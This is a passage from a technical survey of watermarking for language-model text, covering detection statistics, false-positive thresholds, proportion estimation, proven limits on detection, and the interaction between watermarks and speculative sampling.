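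Softer sampling rules such as GumbelSoft restore some variety but bias the distribution. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) reports that, with a reused key, the diversity of outputs for the same prompt stayed within 1.3% of the unwatermarked level. However, its proof of fidelity holds only when averaged over keys, so it does not cover a single reused key.

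### What repeated queries reveal

Repeated noise can also reveal a watermark to outsiders. If a user asks for a random bit twenty times, the probability of getting the same one every time by chance is about two in a million. But greedy decoding or stored replies could produce the same result. A better test keeps the question the same and changes the context window, for example by replacing the five dots between digits with five dashes. Greedy decoding would usually repeat the model's most likely digit in both cases, whereas a keyed sampler's digit depends on the separator.

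*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Water-Probe, which looks for consistent biases of this kind. It identified almost all the mainstream watermarks tested and rarely flagged a model without one. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents statistical tests for the three most popular families of watermark, including some designed to preserve the model's distribution. With a limited number of queries, the tests detected the watermarks in a range of open models and estimated some of the watermarks' settings. The tests also proved practical on commercial APIs.

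Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the key more randomly, so that biases from different keys cancel out across replies. The detector then has to try more keys, which increases its computing time and the amount of evidence it needs.

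## The statistics of detection

Most detectors of Gumbel-delta reweighting keep one number per position, the uniform value U that the pseudorandom function gave to the token there. The calculations below assume new noise at every position, except those for repeats.

### The law of the winning uniform

A person who writes without the key chooses tokens independently of the noise, so each U is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the person's style, language or subject. The provider can therefore set a threshold without collecting any human writing. Statisticians call a quantity whose distribution stays the same in this way a pivot. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) builds a general theory of watermark detection on pivots.

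In watermarked text the values are higher. The software writes token w if (ln U)/p is larger for w than for any other token. Suppose w has the value r. Then w wins if every other token v has a value of at most r^(pᵥ/p_w). The values are independent, so these probabilities multiply and their exponents add up to (1 − p_w)/p_w. Token w therefore wins with probability r^(1/p_w − 1), and adding up all the tokens gives the density of the winning value:

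f(r) = Σ_w r^(1/p_w − 1).

This short proof comes from Ma (2026), *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*. For the running example, where A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the density is r + r^(7/3) + r⁴, which rises from 0 at r = 0 to 3 at r = 1. Winning values average 0.73, compared with 0.5 for uniform values, and only 25% of them are below 0.6, compared with 60% of uniform values. If one token is certain, the density is 1 everywhere, so its winning value gives no evidence of the watermark.

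The detector usually can't compute f because it doesn't know the probabilities. But whatever the probabilities are, f never decreases as U increases, so any score that increases with U will have a higher average in watermarked text than in other text. The choice of score determines how much text the detector needs.

### Aaronson's score

Aaronson proposed scoring each token as −ln(1 − U), where U is the token's keyed pseudorandom number. The score is 0.69 for a U of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. It exceeds s when U exceeds 1 − e^(−s). Without a watermark, U is uniform between 0 and 1, so this happens with probability e^(−s). The score then follows the standard exponential distribution, which has a mean of 1.

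The detector adds up the scores of all T tokens. For two tokens, the density of the total at s is the integral of e^(−x) e^(−(s−x)) over x from 0 to s, or s e^(−s). Each further token adds another integration of the same kind, and after T tokens the density is

s^(T−1) e^(−s) / (T − 1)!.

The total score of text without a watermark follows the Gamma distribution with shape T, which is unrelated to Gamma reweighting. Its mean and variance are both T. The probability that the total is at least s is e^(−s) times the sum of sᵏ/k! for k from 0 to T − 1, so the provider can calculate the false positive rate exactly.

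The average score in watermarked text follows from the density. When A wins, its value has the density 2r, the same as the larger of two uniform numbers. Its score then behaves like the larger of two exponential variables, whose mean is 1 + 1/2. When C wins, with probability 1/5, its score behaves like the largest of five, with a mean of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 2.28. In general, the mean is the harmonic number of 1/p, which mathematicians also define for fractions. For B it is 1.92. Weighting these means by the tokens' probabilities gives

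0.5 × 1.50 + 0.3 × 1.92 + 0.2 × 2.28 = 1.78.

For a false positive rate of one in a million, the threshold for 100 tokens is about 155. Watermarked text with the example's probabilities at every position has an average total of 178 and a standard deviation of 12, so about 97% of such texts are detected. At 55 tokens, the average total barely reaches the threshold for that length, and roughly half are detected. Detecting 95% takes about 92 tokens.

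If every position instead has two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the average score is only 1.048, and the average total reaches the threshold at about 10,000 tokens. The excess over chance is 16 times smaller than in the example, and the amount of text needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the excess. Similarly, Lattimore cites Aaronson's general result that detection succeeds with high probability once the number of tokens is on the order of ln(1/δ)/H², where δ is the false positive rate and H is the average entropy per token.

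### Scores that use the model

A detector that knows the next-token distribution can do much better by using the log-likelihood ratio. Under Gumbel-delta reweighting, a token with probability p scores −ln p if the key selects it and minus infinity otherwise. One edited word therefore cancels all the evidence in the rest of the text. A slightly wrong prompt or temperature can have the same effect, because the detector may then predict a different token.

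Hu and colleagues fix this with a maximin score. They assume that the text came from some distribution within a total variation distance d of the keyed one, and choose the score whose average is highest in the worst such case. For Gumbel-delta, if the key selects a token whose probability is p, that token scores ln((1 − d)/p) and every other token scores ln(d/(1 − p)), provided that d is at most 1 − p. Otherwise all tokens score zero. With d = 0.1 and B as the selected token, B scores 1.10 instead of 1.20, while A and C score −1.95 instead of minus infinity.

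The threshold comes from a bound that applies when, without a watermark, e raised to each token's score averages at most 1 given the text before it. The product of these values over the whole text is e raised to the total score, and it also averages at most 1. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches e^t with probability at most e^(−t), so the total score reaches t with at most that probability. For a false positive rate of one in a million, a threshold of 13.8 is enough for text of any length. Hu and colleagues recommend trying several values of d and keeping the highest total, which adds the logarithm of the number of values to the threshold. With eleven values, the threshold rises to 16.2.

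Hu and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the text follows the model's unwatermarked distribution, but a person's writing may not follow it. The plain likelihood ratio still averages 1 over keys for any fixed token, but the maximin version does not. With d = 0.1 in the running example, e raised to the score averages 0.97 for someone who always writes A and 1.04 for someone who always writes C. Over 100 tokens, the second average compounds to about 70. The e^(−t) guarantee could therefore fail for a writer who consistently prefers words to which the model gives low probability.

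### Scores that do without the model

Hu and Huang use a simpler quantity, the U score. For Gumbel-delta, it is U itself. For Gamma reweighting, it is (position + ½) / vocabulary size, where position is the token's place in the shuffled vocabulary, counted from 0. Without a watermark, every position is equally likely, whereas watermarked tokens tend to come later. If A, B and C are the only possible tokens in a large vocabulary, the average U score is 0.67 under Gamma and 0.73 under Gumbel-delta.

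To get a p-value from a total of s over T tokens, Hu and Huang use the Chernoff bound. For Gumbel-delta, the probability of reaching s by chance is at most

((e^λ − 1)/λ)^T × e^(−λs)

for every positive λ, and the detector uses the λ that makes this smallest. The formula for Gamma is almost the same for a large vocabulary.

The table compares these scores and ln U, which Kuditipudi and colleagues used. Each figure is roughly the number of tokens at which the average total score of watermarked text reaches the threshold for a false positive rate of one in a million.

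| Reweighting and score | Needs the model | Probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-delta, log-likelihood ratio | Yes | 14 | 250 |
| Gumbel-delta, Aaronson's score | No | 55 | 10,000 |
| Gumbel-delta, U score | No | 34 | 34,000 |
| Gumbel-delta, ln U | No | 34 | 57,000 |
| Gamma, log-likelihood ratio | Yes | 24 | 2,000 |
| Gamma, U score | No | 66 | 170,000 |

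Aaronson's score is the worst of the three model-free scores for Gumbel-delta in the first case and the best in the second. When a token with probability 0.01 is chosen, its U is usually very close to 1. Aaronson's score then averages 5.2, while the U score can't exceed 1 and ln U can't exceed 0. With more evenly spread probabilities, values that close to 1 are less informative, and the provider has to raise the threshold because they also produce high scores by chance.

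Knowing the model's probabilities helps most when entropy is low. With two possible tokens at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it reduces the text needed by a factor of 40 compared with Aaronson's score. Hu and Huang tested both kinds of detection on open-ended text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. For Gumbel-delta, the average of −ln(p-value) per token was 2.10 with the maximin score and 0.47 with the U score. For Gamma, it was 0.38 and 0.13. At those rates, reaching a p-value of one in a million takes about 7 tokens for Gumbel-delta with the maximin score and 107 for Gamma with the U score. The maximin figures assume that the detector has the model's probabilities.

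### The best score in the worst case

If every position had the same known distribution, the best score based on U alone would be ln f(U). The actual distributions are unknown and change from token to token, so Li and colleagues assume only that no token has a probability above 1 − Δ, for some Δ that the provider chooses. They fix the false positive rate and look for the score whose miss rate falls fastest as the text gets longer, under the least favourable distributions this assumption allows.

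They prove that the most unfavourable distribution is the most concentrated one. For Δ = 0.1 it has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the best score is the log-likelihood ratio for that case,

ln(U^(1/9) + U⁹).

For Δ = 0.5, the worst case is a fair coin and the best score is ln(2U), which differs from ln U only by a constant. This explains why ln U does well in the table's first column. Li and colleagues also prove that Aaronson's score beats ln U when Δ is between 0.001 and about 0.178, and that ln U is better above that range. In 4,997 next-token distributions from GPT-3.5, the most likely token had a probability above 0.82 in 57% of cases, which favours Aaronson's score and agrees with earlier experiments.

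A wrong choice of Δ can reduce detection power but doesn't affect the false positive rate, since U is still uniform in text written without the key. Some positions will always break the assumption. In the same data, the top probability exceeded 0.99 about 30% of the time. Li and colleagues show that the guaranteed rate at which misses decline is then proportional to the share of positions that satisfy the assumption. Their optimality result also applies only to detectors that add up a score for each token, and only in the limit of long texts.

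Lattimore looks for a detection rule that adapts to the text's actual distributions instead of one designed for the worst case. The score is 1/√(1 − U), minus a constant that makes its average zero on unwatermarked text. For a U of 0.9999, Aaronson's score is 9.2 and this one is 100 before the subtraction. To stop a single token from deciding the result, Lattimore caps the score at √(n/ln(1/δ)) for n tokens and a false positive rate of δ, which is 27 for 10,000 tokens and a rate of one in a million. The detection threshold comes from simulation.

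The advantage is greatest when a rare token occasionally replaces a nearly certain one. If the rare token has probability β, Lattimore's detector needs a number of tokens proportional to 1/β, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is roughly how much text it takes for enough rare tokens to appear. Aaronson's score needs more text, an amount that grows with 1/H², where H is the entropy. This is because the score's average rises at most in proportion to H, while the random variation in its total over n tokens grows with √n.

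Lattimore proves that the new detector is optimal up to logarithmic factors when the distributions at different positions are independent draws from a common source and the detector has no information about which tokens are likely. Real text satisfies neither condition. In brief tests, the new score beat Aaronson's on artificial examples like the one above but did slightly worse on real text. In theory, it is also weaker when the next token is certain at most positions and close to a coin toss at a few.

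Lattimore suggests using a substitute model for that situation, one that takes little compute to run and gives low weight to positions where the next token is predictable. If a share β of the positions are coin tosses and the rest are certain, this would reduce the amount of text needed from order 1/β² to order 1/β. The weights depend only on the text, so the detector can still set an exact threshold by simulating the noise.

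### Testing the whole distribution

Another option is to test whether the values as a whole look uniform, without choosing a score in advance. Many goodness-of-fit tests do this. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the share of values below some point and the share expected by chance. In the running example this gap is about 0.35, near U = 0.6. The chi-squared test sorts the values into equal bins and compares the counts.

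*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* compared eight such tests with the best of the usual scores on text from three open models. The table shows the percentage of Gumbel-max texts each detector missed.

| Temperature and length | Best usual score | Anderson-Darling test | Chi-squared test | Range of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 200 tokens | 18.5 | 15.5 | 18.5 | 15.5–36.8 |
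| 0.3, 400 tokens | 15.1 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.9–10.7 |
| 0.7, 200 tokens | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3–0.9 |
| 0.7, 400 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2–0.4 |

The paper attributes the largest improvement, which is at low temperature in the longer texts, to repetition. A model at temperature 0.3 tends to repeat phrases, so the same values of U recur and form clusters that a goodness-of-fit test can detect even when their average is close to one half. The tests flagged between 0.4% and 1.5% of human texts.

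This advantage is partly suspect because the tests assume independent values, and human writing also contains repetition. A test that detects clusters would also respond to a song's chorus or standard legal wording.

### Repeated values

Repetition also undermines the simpler scores. Suppose a person writes 100 tokens that yield only 50 distinct values, each occurring twice. Aaronson's total score is then twice a Gamma variable with shape 50 instead of a Gamma variable with shape 100, so it has the same mean but a larger variance. The threshold of 155, chosen to give one false positive in a million, now gives about one in 2,800.

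In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) cite examples of repetition in literature, such as Mark Antony's "Brutus is an honourable man". They group a text's positions by context window and, within each group, by token. When two positions share both window and token, the second position's value is an exact copy of the first and adds no evidence, while two positions that share only the window have different values from the same list of noise.

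Detectors commonly count each combination of window and token only once. Cai and colleagues extend a worst-case analysis like Li and colleagues' to whole groups of positions, and show that counting each combination once is also the best policy in the worst case. Their optimal rule for Gumbel-max sampling discards every repeated value and adds up the scores for the rest. But for some patterns of repetition and values of Δ, no single pair of best rule and worst distribution exists, and they can only describe where the optimal solution fails. For watermarks based on inverse transform sampling, discarding copies is harmless but insufficient, because different tokens with the same window share one random number and the optimal score has to account for this.

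Discarding copies restores the intended false positive rate, but goodness-of-fit tests lose the extra power they get from repetition. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a provider that may accuse someone based on the result.

### Averaging over possible models

Ma avoids committing to a single Δ. The method considers distributions in which the top token has probability 1 − Δ and J other tokens share the remainder equally. For these, the density of the winning value is

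U^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + J × U^(J/Δ − 1).

With Δ = 0.1 and J = 1, this is the density behind Li and colleagues' score. Ma averages such densities over many values of Δ and J, along with densities from a second family that divides the remainder unevenly. Because a uniform value has density 1, this average is itself a likelihood ratio, and computing it doesn't require the model.

The weights in the average are assumptions about what next-token distributions look like. As with Δ, bad weights reduce power but do not raise the false positive rate. Ma simulated many kinds of distribution and compared each rule's miss rate with that of the best rule tested. The largest gap was 0.8 percentage points for the full average and 9.6 for a simpler version that always spread the remainder over the entire vocabulary.

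On text from two open models, the full average also beat the simpler version in all eight settings where there was room for improvement, but the best established scores generally did even better. The method protects against a badly chosen score but performs slightly worse than a well-chosen one.

### Sequential tests

All these thresholds assume that the detector tests a text once, at a fixed length. A platform that monitors a chatbot account may want to check after every token and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary test raises the false positive rate. A detector that kept testing an endless text at the same significance level would eventually flag every human writer.

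Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, solve this with a running product of e-values, which average at most 1 when the text has no watermark. For such text, Ville's inequality limits the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α to at most α, however long the text is. The detector can therefore check the product after every token and flag the text once the product reaches a million, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm.

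A simple choice is 2U, which averages 1 when U is uniform. The average of ln U in watermarked text is −Σp², so in the running example the logarithm of the product grows by an average of ln 2 − 0.38, or 0.31 nats per token, and the product reaches a million after about 44 tokens. Using f(U) itself gives the fastest possible growth, 0.35 nats per token, which shortens this to about 39 tokens. A detector that keeps only U cannot reach the entropy limit of 1.03 nats. When the token probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, 2U is a bad choice because the logarithm falls by an average of 0.29 nats per token even in watermarked text.

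The e-value therefore has to suit the text. Su and colleagues estimate a suitable function from the tokens seen so far, using the fact that the density of U is non-decreasing, and apply it to the next token. Because the estimate doesn't use that token's value, the guarantee holds however poor the estimate is. They prove that, under certain conditions, the product eventually exceeds any threshold in watermarked text. In their experiments, the method was competitive with tests designed for a fixed length and sometimes better.

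Ma's likelihood ratio is also an e-value when computed exactly, but the faster version, which interpolates between stored values, has not been proven to be one. Both methods need new noise at each position, because otherwise the detector can multiply the same evidence into the product twice when a phrase repeats.

### Estimating the share of watermarked text

People often edit a chatbot's text or insert parts of it into their own. With the running example's probabilities, if only one token in five comes from the watermarked model, the average of Aaronson's score falls from 1.78 to 1.16 per token. The average total then reaches the one-in-a-million threshold at about 1,000 tokens instead of 55.

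A teacher or editor may care less about whether a document contains any watermarked text than about how much. For a share ε, the average value of U in the example is

0.5 + 0.23ε,

so an observed average of 0.57 suggests a share of about 30%. But this calculation uses the probabilities of A, B and C. A document written entirely by the model, with two tokens of probability 0.89 and 0.11 at every position, would also have an average of 0.57. A small amount of high-entropy watermarked text can look much like a large amount of low-entropy text.

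*Sample Complexities of Estimating Gumbel–Max Watermark Proportions* (Chai and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier method that avoids this problem by using a separate sample of purely watermarked text with similar probabilities. Its error can shrink with the inverse square root of the text's length, so four times as much text halves the error. Someone checking a single document rarely has such a sample.

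Without it, Chai and Wang assume only that no token has a probability above 1 − Δ. They construct an estimator from the values of U whose worst-case error after N tokens shrinks as

N^(−(2/π) arctan √Δ).

For Δ = 0.1, the exponent is about −0.195, so halving the error takes 35 times as much text. For Δ = 0.01, halving it takes more than 50,000 times as much. There is also a proof that no estimator based only on U can substantially improve on this.

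The detector can in principle do better if it uses the noise of every candidate token, not only the chosen one. Some combinations can't occur in watermarked text. With two tokens and Δ = 0.1, the software would never write a token whose value is 0.1 when the other's is 0.9, whatever their probabilities. Each such case must come from unwatermarked text, so counting them helps estimate the share. Chai and Wang's second estimator counts the occurrences of a chosen event, and its error again falls with the square root of the length. But the number of tokens it needs also contains the factor (1/Δ)^(V−1), where V is the size of the vocabulary. With Δ = 0.1, this factor is 100 for three tokens and a number with 50,000 digits for a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

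These limits describe the worst case, in which watermarked tokens can be scattered anywhere and the next-token distributions can be as unfavorable as the assumption allows. Pasted text usually comes in continuous passages, which give a detector more information. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) fits Gumbel-max scores with two models that use this continuity. In the hidden Markov model, each token is either watermarked or not, and that state can persist from one token to the next. The change-point model estimates where watermarked passages begin and end. Both describe the scores of watermarked tokens with a one-parameter family of densities, where the parameter is the strength of the signal. The models replace the unknown next-token distributions with an assumption about their overall effect, so the estimated share of watermarked tokens depends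 on how well that assumption fits the document.

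## Proved limits on detection, fidelity and speed

The proofs in this section cover whole classes of samplers and scores, whereas earlier sections compared particular ones. One group establishes a minimum miss rate for any watermark that stays within a given distance of the model's distribution. Another shows that watermarks interfere with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up generation.

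### The minimum miss rate

Suppose a person who has never used the model happens to write a text x. A detector with a false positive rate of a can flag this text only under certain keys, whose total probability is at most a. When the watermarked model writes x, the detector catches it only if the key is one of these. So the probability that the model writes x and the detector catches it is at most a. It is also at most Q(x), the probability that the model writes x at all. Adding up the smaller of these two limits over all texts gives the highest possible detection rate, and what remains is the lowest possible miss rate:

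Σₓ (Q(x) − a)₊,

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (Haiyun He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for every watermark that leaves the distribution over whole replies unchanged, whatever its sampler and detector. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) had already derived the same expression. (The measure of watermark strength in an earlier section comes from a different group, Weiqing He, Li and colleagues.)

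For example, a short factual question might have one reply with probability 0.9, with the other 0.1 spread over many rare replies. If a is 0.01, the likely reply contributes 0.89 to the sum and the rare ones contribute nothing, so the detector misses at least 89% of the model's replies. Many people would also give the likely reply, so a detector that flagged it more often would flag their text more often too.

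Changing the distribution lowers the minimum. Suppose the provider accepts a total variation distance of 0.1 between the watermarked and original distributions over replies. It can then cut the likely reply's probability to 0.8 and spread the difference over rare replies, which lowers the minimum to 0.79. Raising any rare reply above 0.01 gains nothing, so at least twenty must share the new total of 0.2. Detection improves by ten percentage points, but the model gives unusual answers twice as often.

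In general, the minimum falls by exactly the distance allowed, until it reaches zero or the rare texts can take no more probability. Huang and colleagues omit the second condition from their simpler formula because they assume at least 1/a possible texts, which ensures that the rare texts can always take enough.

These probabilities refer to whole replies, and even the most likely text of a long reply can be very improbable. If every position has the running example's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the most likely 20-token text has a probability just under one in a million, so the bound is zero at a false positive rate of one in a million. Low-entropy text must be much longer before the bound reaches zero. The table applies the bound, at the same false positive rate, to text in which every position has two possible tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01.

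| Tokens | Minimum miss rate, no distortion | Minimum miss rate, distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 82% |
| 250 | 51% | 41% |
| 500 | 4% | 0% |
| 650 | 1% | 0% |

No watermark that preserves the distribution can be detected in half of these texts before about 250 tokens. Gumbel-delta reweighting with the log-likelihood ratio reaches the threshold at roughly that length, so no other sampler could do much better.

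The bound assumes that the limit on the false-positive rate holds for every text a person might write, including the model's most likely reply. A provider that limited only the average rate over actual human writing could flag unusual texts more often, and the bound would not apply.

### Schemes that reach the minimum

Huang and colleagues describe a watermark that reaches the minimum. The provider seeds the model's ordinary sampling with the key, so the key and the prompt determine the whole reply. The detector runs the model again with the same key and prompt, and flags a text only if it matches the result exactly. If the reply's probability Q(x) is greater than a, the detector also uses a keyed random draw to count the match only with probability a/Q(x). For the factual question above, it would flag the common reply one time in ninety.

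This scheme needs the model and the exact prompt, and a single changed word breaks the match. Huang and colleagues suggest using it to check whether the responses in a training dataset came from a particular model, since such datasets often include the prompts.

He, Liu and colleagues ask whether a provider could do better by redesigning the shared randomness, the random values that the sampler and the detector have in common. Fixed shared randomness has a distribution that doesn't depend on the model, such as a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. When the randomness is optimised, the provider fits its distribution to the model's probabilities.

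For a fixed uniform number, their construction gives each possible text x its own stretch of the line from 0 to 1, with length Q(x) or a, whichever is smaller. Suppose that A, B and C in the running example are complete replies and that a is 0.25. A gets the stretch from 0 to 0.25, B gets 0.25 to 0.5, and C gets 0.5 to 0.7. If the shared number falls in one of these stretches, the software writes that reply and the detector recognises the match. If it falls between 0.7 and 1, the software writes A five times in six and B one time in six, and the detector reports nothing. Every reply keeps its original probability, and the miss rate is 0.3, which is the minimum. But the detector needs the model's probabilities to locate the stretches.

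Discrete randomness can fail because it may not divide into events with the required probabilities. In this example, if the shared randomness is a single fair coin flip, no detector reaches the minimum, even one that can make random decisions of its own.

Optimising the shared randomness allows a simpler detector but does not lower the minimum any further. Each random value can correspond to one reply or to none, and the detector only checks whether the text is that reply. The probability that the value corresponds to a given reply x is again the smaller of Q(x) and a.

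He, Liu and colleagues call this detector model-agnostic because its rule doesn't refer to the model's probabilities, but the random values still depend on those probabilities. Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that if the shared randomness depends on the model, the function that regenerates it from a key needs the model as well. The provider could store the values or send them to the detector, but a detector with only a key and a text could not recompute them.

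The same simple detector works very badly with fixed uniform randomness. The random value would have to identify the right text among all possible texts, and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ ten-token texts. The usual detectors for Gumbel-delta also use uniform numbers and no model, but they avoid this problem by adding up evidence from each token.

The lower bound holds for every watermark. The matching result proves that a sampler and a detector with the minimum miss rate exist, but it gives no practical way to build them for a model that writes one token at a time. The construction needs the probability of every complete reply, and there are far too many replies to list. He, Liu and colleagues have published a version that applies the rule to each token separately and adds up the scores, but the proof of optimality for whole replies doesn't cover it. The theory also doesn't account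 for users editing or paraphrasing the text.

### Designing for low entropy

Huang and colleagues also show that, for independent tokens with an average entropy of h, the number of tokens a watermark needs for low error rates grows as (1/h) ln(1/h). The guarantees for earlier watermarks required a number that grew as 1/h². For h = 0.01 nats, ignoring constant factors, this is 460 tokens instead of 10,000.

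The logarithm in the required text length comes from the hardest case, in which each token is nearly certain and has one rare alternative with probability ε. A text shorter than about 1/ε tokens may well contain only the likely token, and a detector that flags this text would also flag people who write it. The entropy per token, h, is roughly ε ln(1/ε), so detection needs about 1/ε tokens, which is roughly (1/h) ln(1/h).

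*HeavyWater and SimplexWater* looks for watermarks that work well at low entropy when the detector doesn't know the model's probabilities. The detector averages a score over the tokens, and the aim is to maximise the detection gap, the difference between the expected scores of watermarked and unwatermarked text. The analysis uses the least favourable next-token distribution in which no token has a probability above λ, where λ is at least one half. More than 90% of the next-token distributions measured on Llama and Mistral models were in the low-entropy range that the analysis covers.

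Once the scores are fixed, the sampler solves an optimal transport problem. It matches tokens with random values so that the expected score is as high as possible while each token keeps its total probability. In the least favourable case there are two tokens, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. The sampler then writes the rare token wherever its score exceeds the likely token's by the largest amount. For λ = 0.9, this means the top 10% of score differences. With many possible random values, the detection gap approaches

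∫ D(u) du, for u from λ to 1,

where D(u) is the score difference that a share u of all differences fall below. The gap depends only on the largest differences, so scores with a heavy upper tail have an advantage.

Gumbel-max sampling is a special case of this design. If the scores are independent Gumbel numbers, the solution adds a constant to each token's score and selects the token with the largest sum. Setting each token's constant to ln p gives the token its correct probability, p. The detection gap is then the entropy of the two-token distribution.

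HeavyWater instead uses lognormal scores, which are exponentials of normally distributed numbers and have a heavier tail than Gumbel noise. If the score is the exponential of a standard normal variable and the token probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the formula gives a gap of 0.064 standard deviations of the score, compared with 0.044 for Gumbel noise, so the detector needs about half as much text. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gaps are about equal, at 0.24 for lognormal scores and 0.25 for Gumbel noise.

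In tests on financial questions and code with three open models, HeavyWater was easier to detect than the other watermarks that preserve the distribution, including Gumbel-max sampling and a 15-round tournament. SimplexWater, a companion method whose scores are all 0 or 1 and come from an error-correcting code, beat the green-list watermark at every level of distortion. Both methods can also trade fidelity for stronger detection. To do this, the software multiplies the probability of high-scoring tokens by 1 + δ and that of low-scoring tokens by 1 − δ, then rescales the result, which biases the distribution.

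The heavy tail also makes high averages more common by chance. The tests used a normal approximation to get p-values for scores without a known exact distribution. The paper reports that this approximation is very accurate at 300 tokens, but it is least reliable for very rare events when scores are this skewed. A provider that needs a false positive rate of one in a million should check the threshold by simulation.

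### Speculative sampling

A large model normally computes one token at a time, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass, which takes little longer. Speculative sampling uses this to save time. A small draft model with distribution q proposes tokens, and the large target model with distribution p checks them:

1. The draft model writes K tokens, one after another.
2. The target model computes its next-token distribution at each of these positions, and at the one after them, in a single pass.
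3. The software goes through the draft in order and accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that the target model favours more than the draft model does, in proportion to p − q.
5. If it accepts all K tokens, it draws one more from the target's distribution.

Suppose the target gives A, B and C their usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the draft model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The software always accepts a drafted A or C. It accepts a drafted B with probability 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and otherwise writes A. B appears with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, A with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and C with probability 0.2, so the output has exactly the target's distribution.

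The acceptance rate is the overlap between the two distributions, Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ), which equals one minus their total variation distance. It is 0.90 in the example. A higher overlap yields more tokens per pass of the large model.

Watermarking only the target model would lose much of the speedup from speculative sampling. For a given code, Gumbel-delta reweighting leaves the target with one possible token, and a draft model that ignores the key proposes that token only by chance. The acceptance rate would drop to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. Hu and Huang therefore apply a reweighting function to the draft model too, using the same code.

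### Agreement under shared Gumbel noise

If both models use Gumbel-delta reweighting with the same noise, the software accepts a draft token exactly when both models select it. The waiting-time form of the Gumbel-max trick gives the probability of this. Let Eᵢ = −ln Uᵢ, which follows the exponential distribution. The target model selects the token with the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ, and the draft model selects the one with the smallest Eᵢ/qᵢ.

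Token i beats a rival j in both models if Eⱼ > rⱼEᵢ, where rⱼ is the larger of pⱼ/pᵢ and qⱼ/qᵢ. If Eᵢ equals t, this happens with probability e^(−rⱼt). The rivals' noise values are independent, so these probabilities multiply. Averaging the product over t, which has the density e^(−t), gives

P(both select i) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ rⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the rivals of i. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, proved this formula in the course of work on counterfactual reasoning, where the question is whether an outcome would have changed under different probabilities.

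| Token | r for each rival | Both models select it | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: 1, C: 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| B | A: 1.667, C: 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| C | A: 2.5, B: 2 | 0.182 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 0.882 | 0.9 |

C accounts for the whole shortfall, even though both models give it the same probability. The most likely alternative to C is A in the target model, while A and B are equally likely in the draft model. For both models to select C, it has to beat A under the target model's probabilities and B under the draft model's. Sometimes it meets only one of these conditions, and the models then select different tokens.

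The formula also limits the shortfall. Each rⱼ is at most max(pⱼ, qⱼ)/min(pᵢ, qᵢ), so if the two distributions are a distance d apart, the probability of agreement is at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). For d = 0.1, this bound is 0.82. The probability of agreement is never less than half the overlap, as Lorberbom and colleagues also show, and it equals the overlap when there are only two possible tokens.

Gamma reweighting is slightly worse here. Averaged over the six possible orders, the overlap between the two models' keyed distributions is 0.867.

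### The no-go theorem

A different sampler cannot remove the shortfall in every case. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no deterministic sampler with shared noise reaches the full overlap for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. Hu and Huang's no-go theorem covers reweighting functions in general, including those like Gamma that leave some choice to chance. It concerns two requirements:

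- Full strength: for every code, the final token has the same keyed distribution R_E(P) as it would without a draft model.
- Full speed: averaged over codes, the acceptance rate equals the overlap of the original distributions.

By the theorem, if the vocabulary has more than two tokens, the only reweighting function that meets both requirements for all pairs of distributions is the one that leaves every distribution unchanged.

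The proof begins with identical draft and target models. Their overlap is 1, so full speed requires the software to accept every draft token. The output then follows the draft model's keyed distribution, which must equal the target model's keyed distribution for full strength. Both models must therefore use the same reweighting function.

When the two models differ, the software cannot accept more often, for a given code, than the two keyed distributions overlap. Full speed therefore requires that the keyed distributions are, on average, no further apart than the original ones. They cannot be closer on average either, because the reweighting is unbiased. The differences between the keyed distributions average to the original differences, and averaging can cancel differences but not enlarge them. At full speed, the average distance must therefore equal the original distance.

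This is possible only if, for practically every code, each token that is at least as probable under the target as under the draft model remains so after reweighting. In particular, a token with the same probability in both models must also have the same keyed probability in both. Gumbel-delta violates this for C in the example, because under some codes C is chosen in one model but not in the other.

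A token's keyed probability can therefore depend only on the code and its own original probability, not on how the rest is divided among its rivals. Call this function F. Hu and Huang show that it has to be the same for every token. The keyed probabilities add up to 1, so for three tokens with probabilities x, y and 1 − x − y,

F(x) + F(y) + F(1 − x − y) = 1.

Merging the first two tokens into one with probability x + y gives

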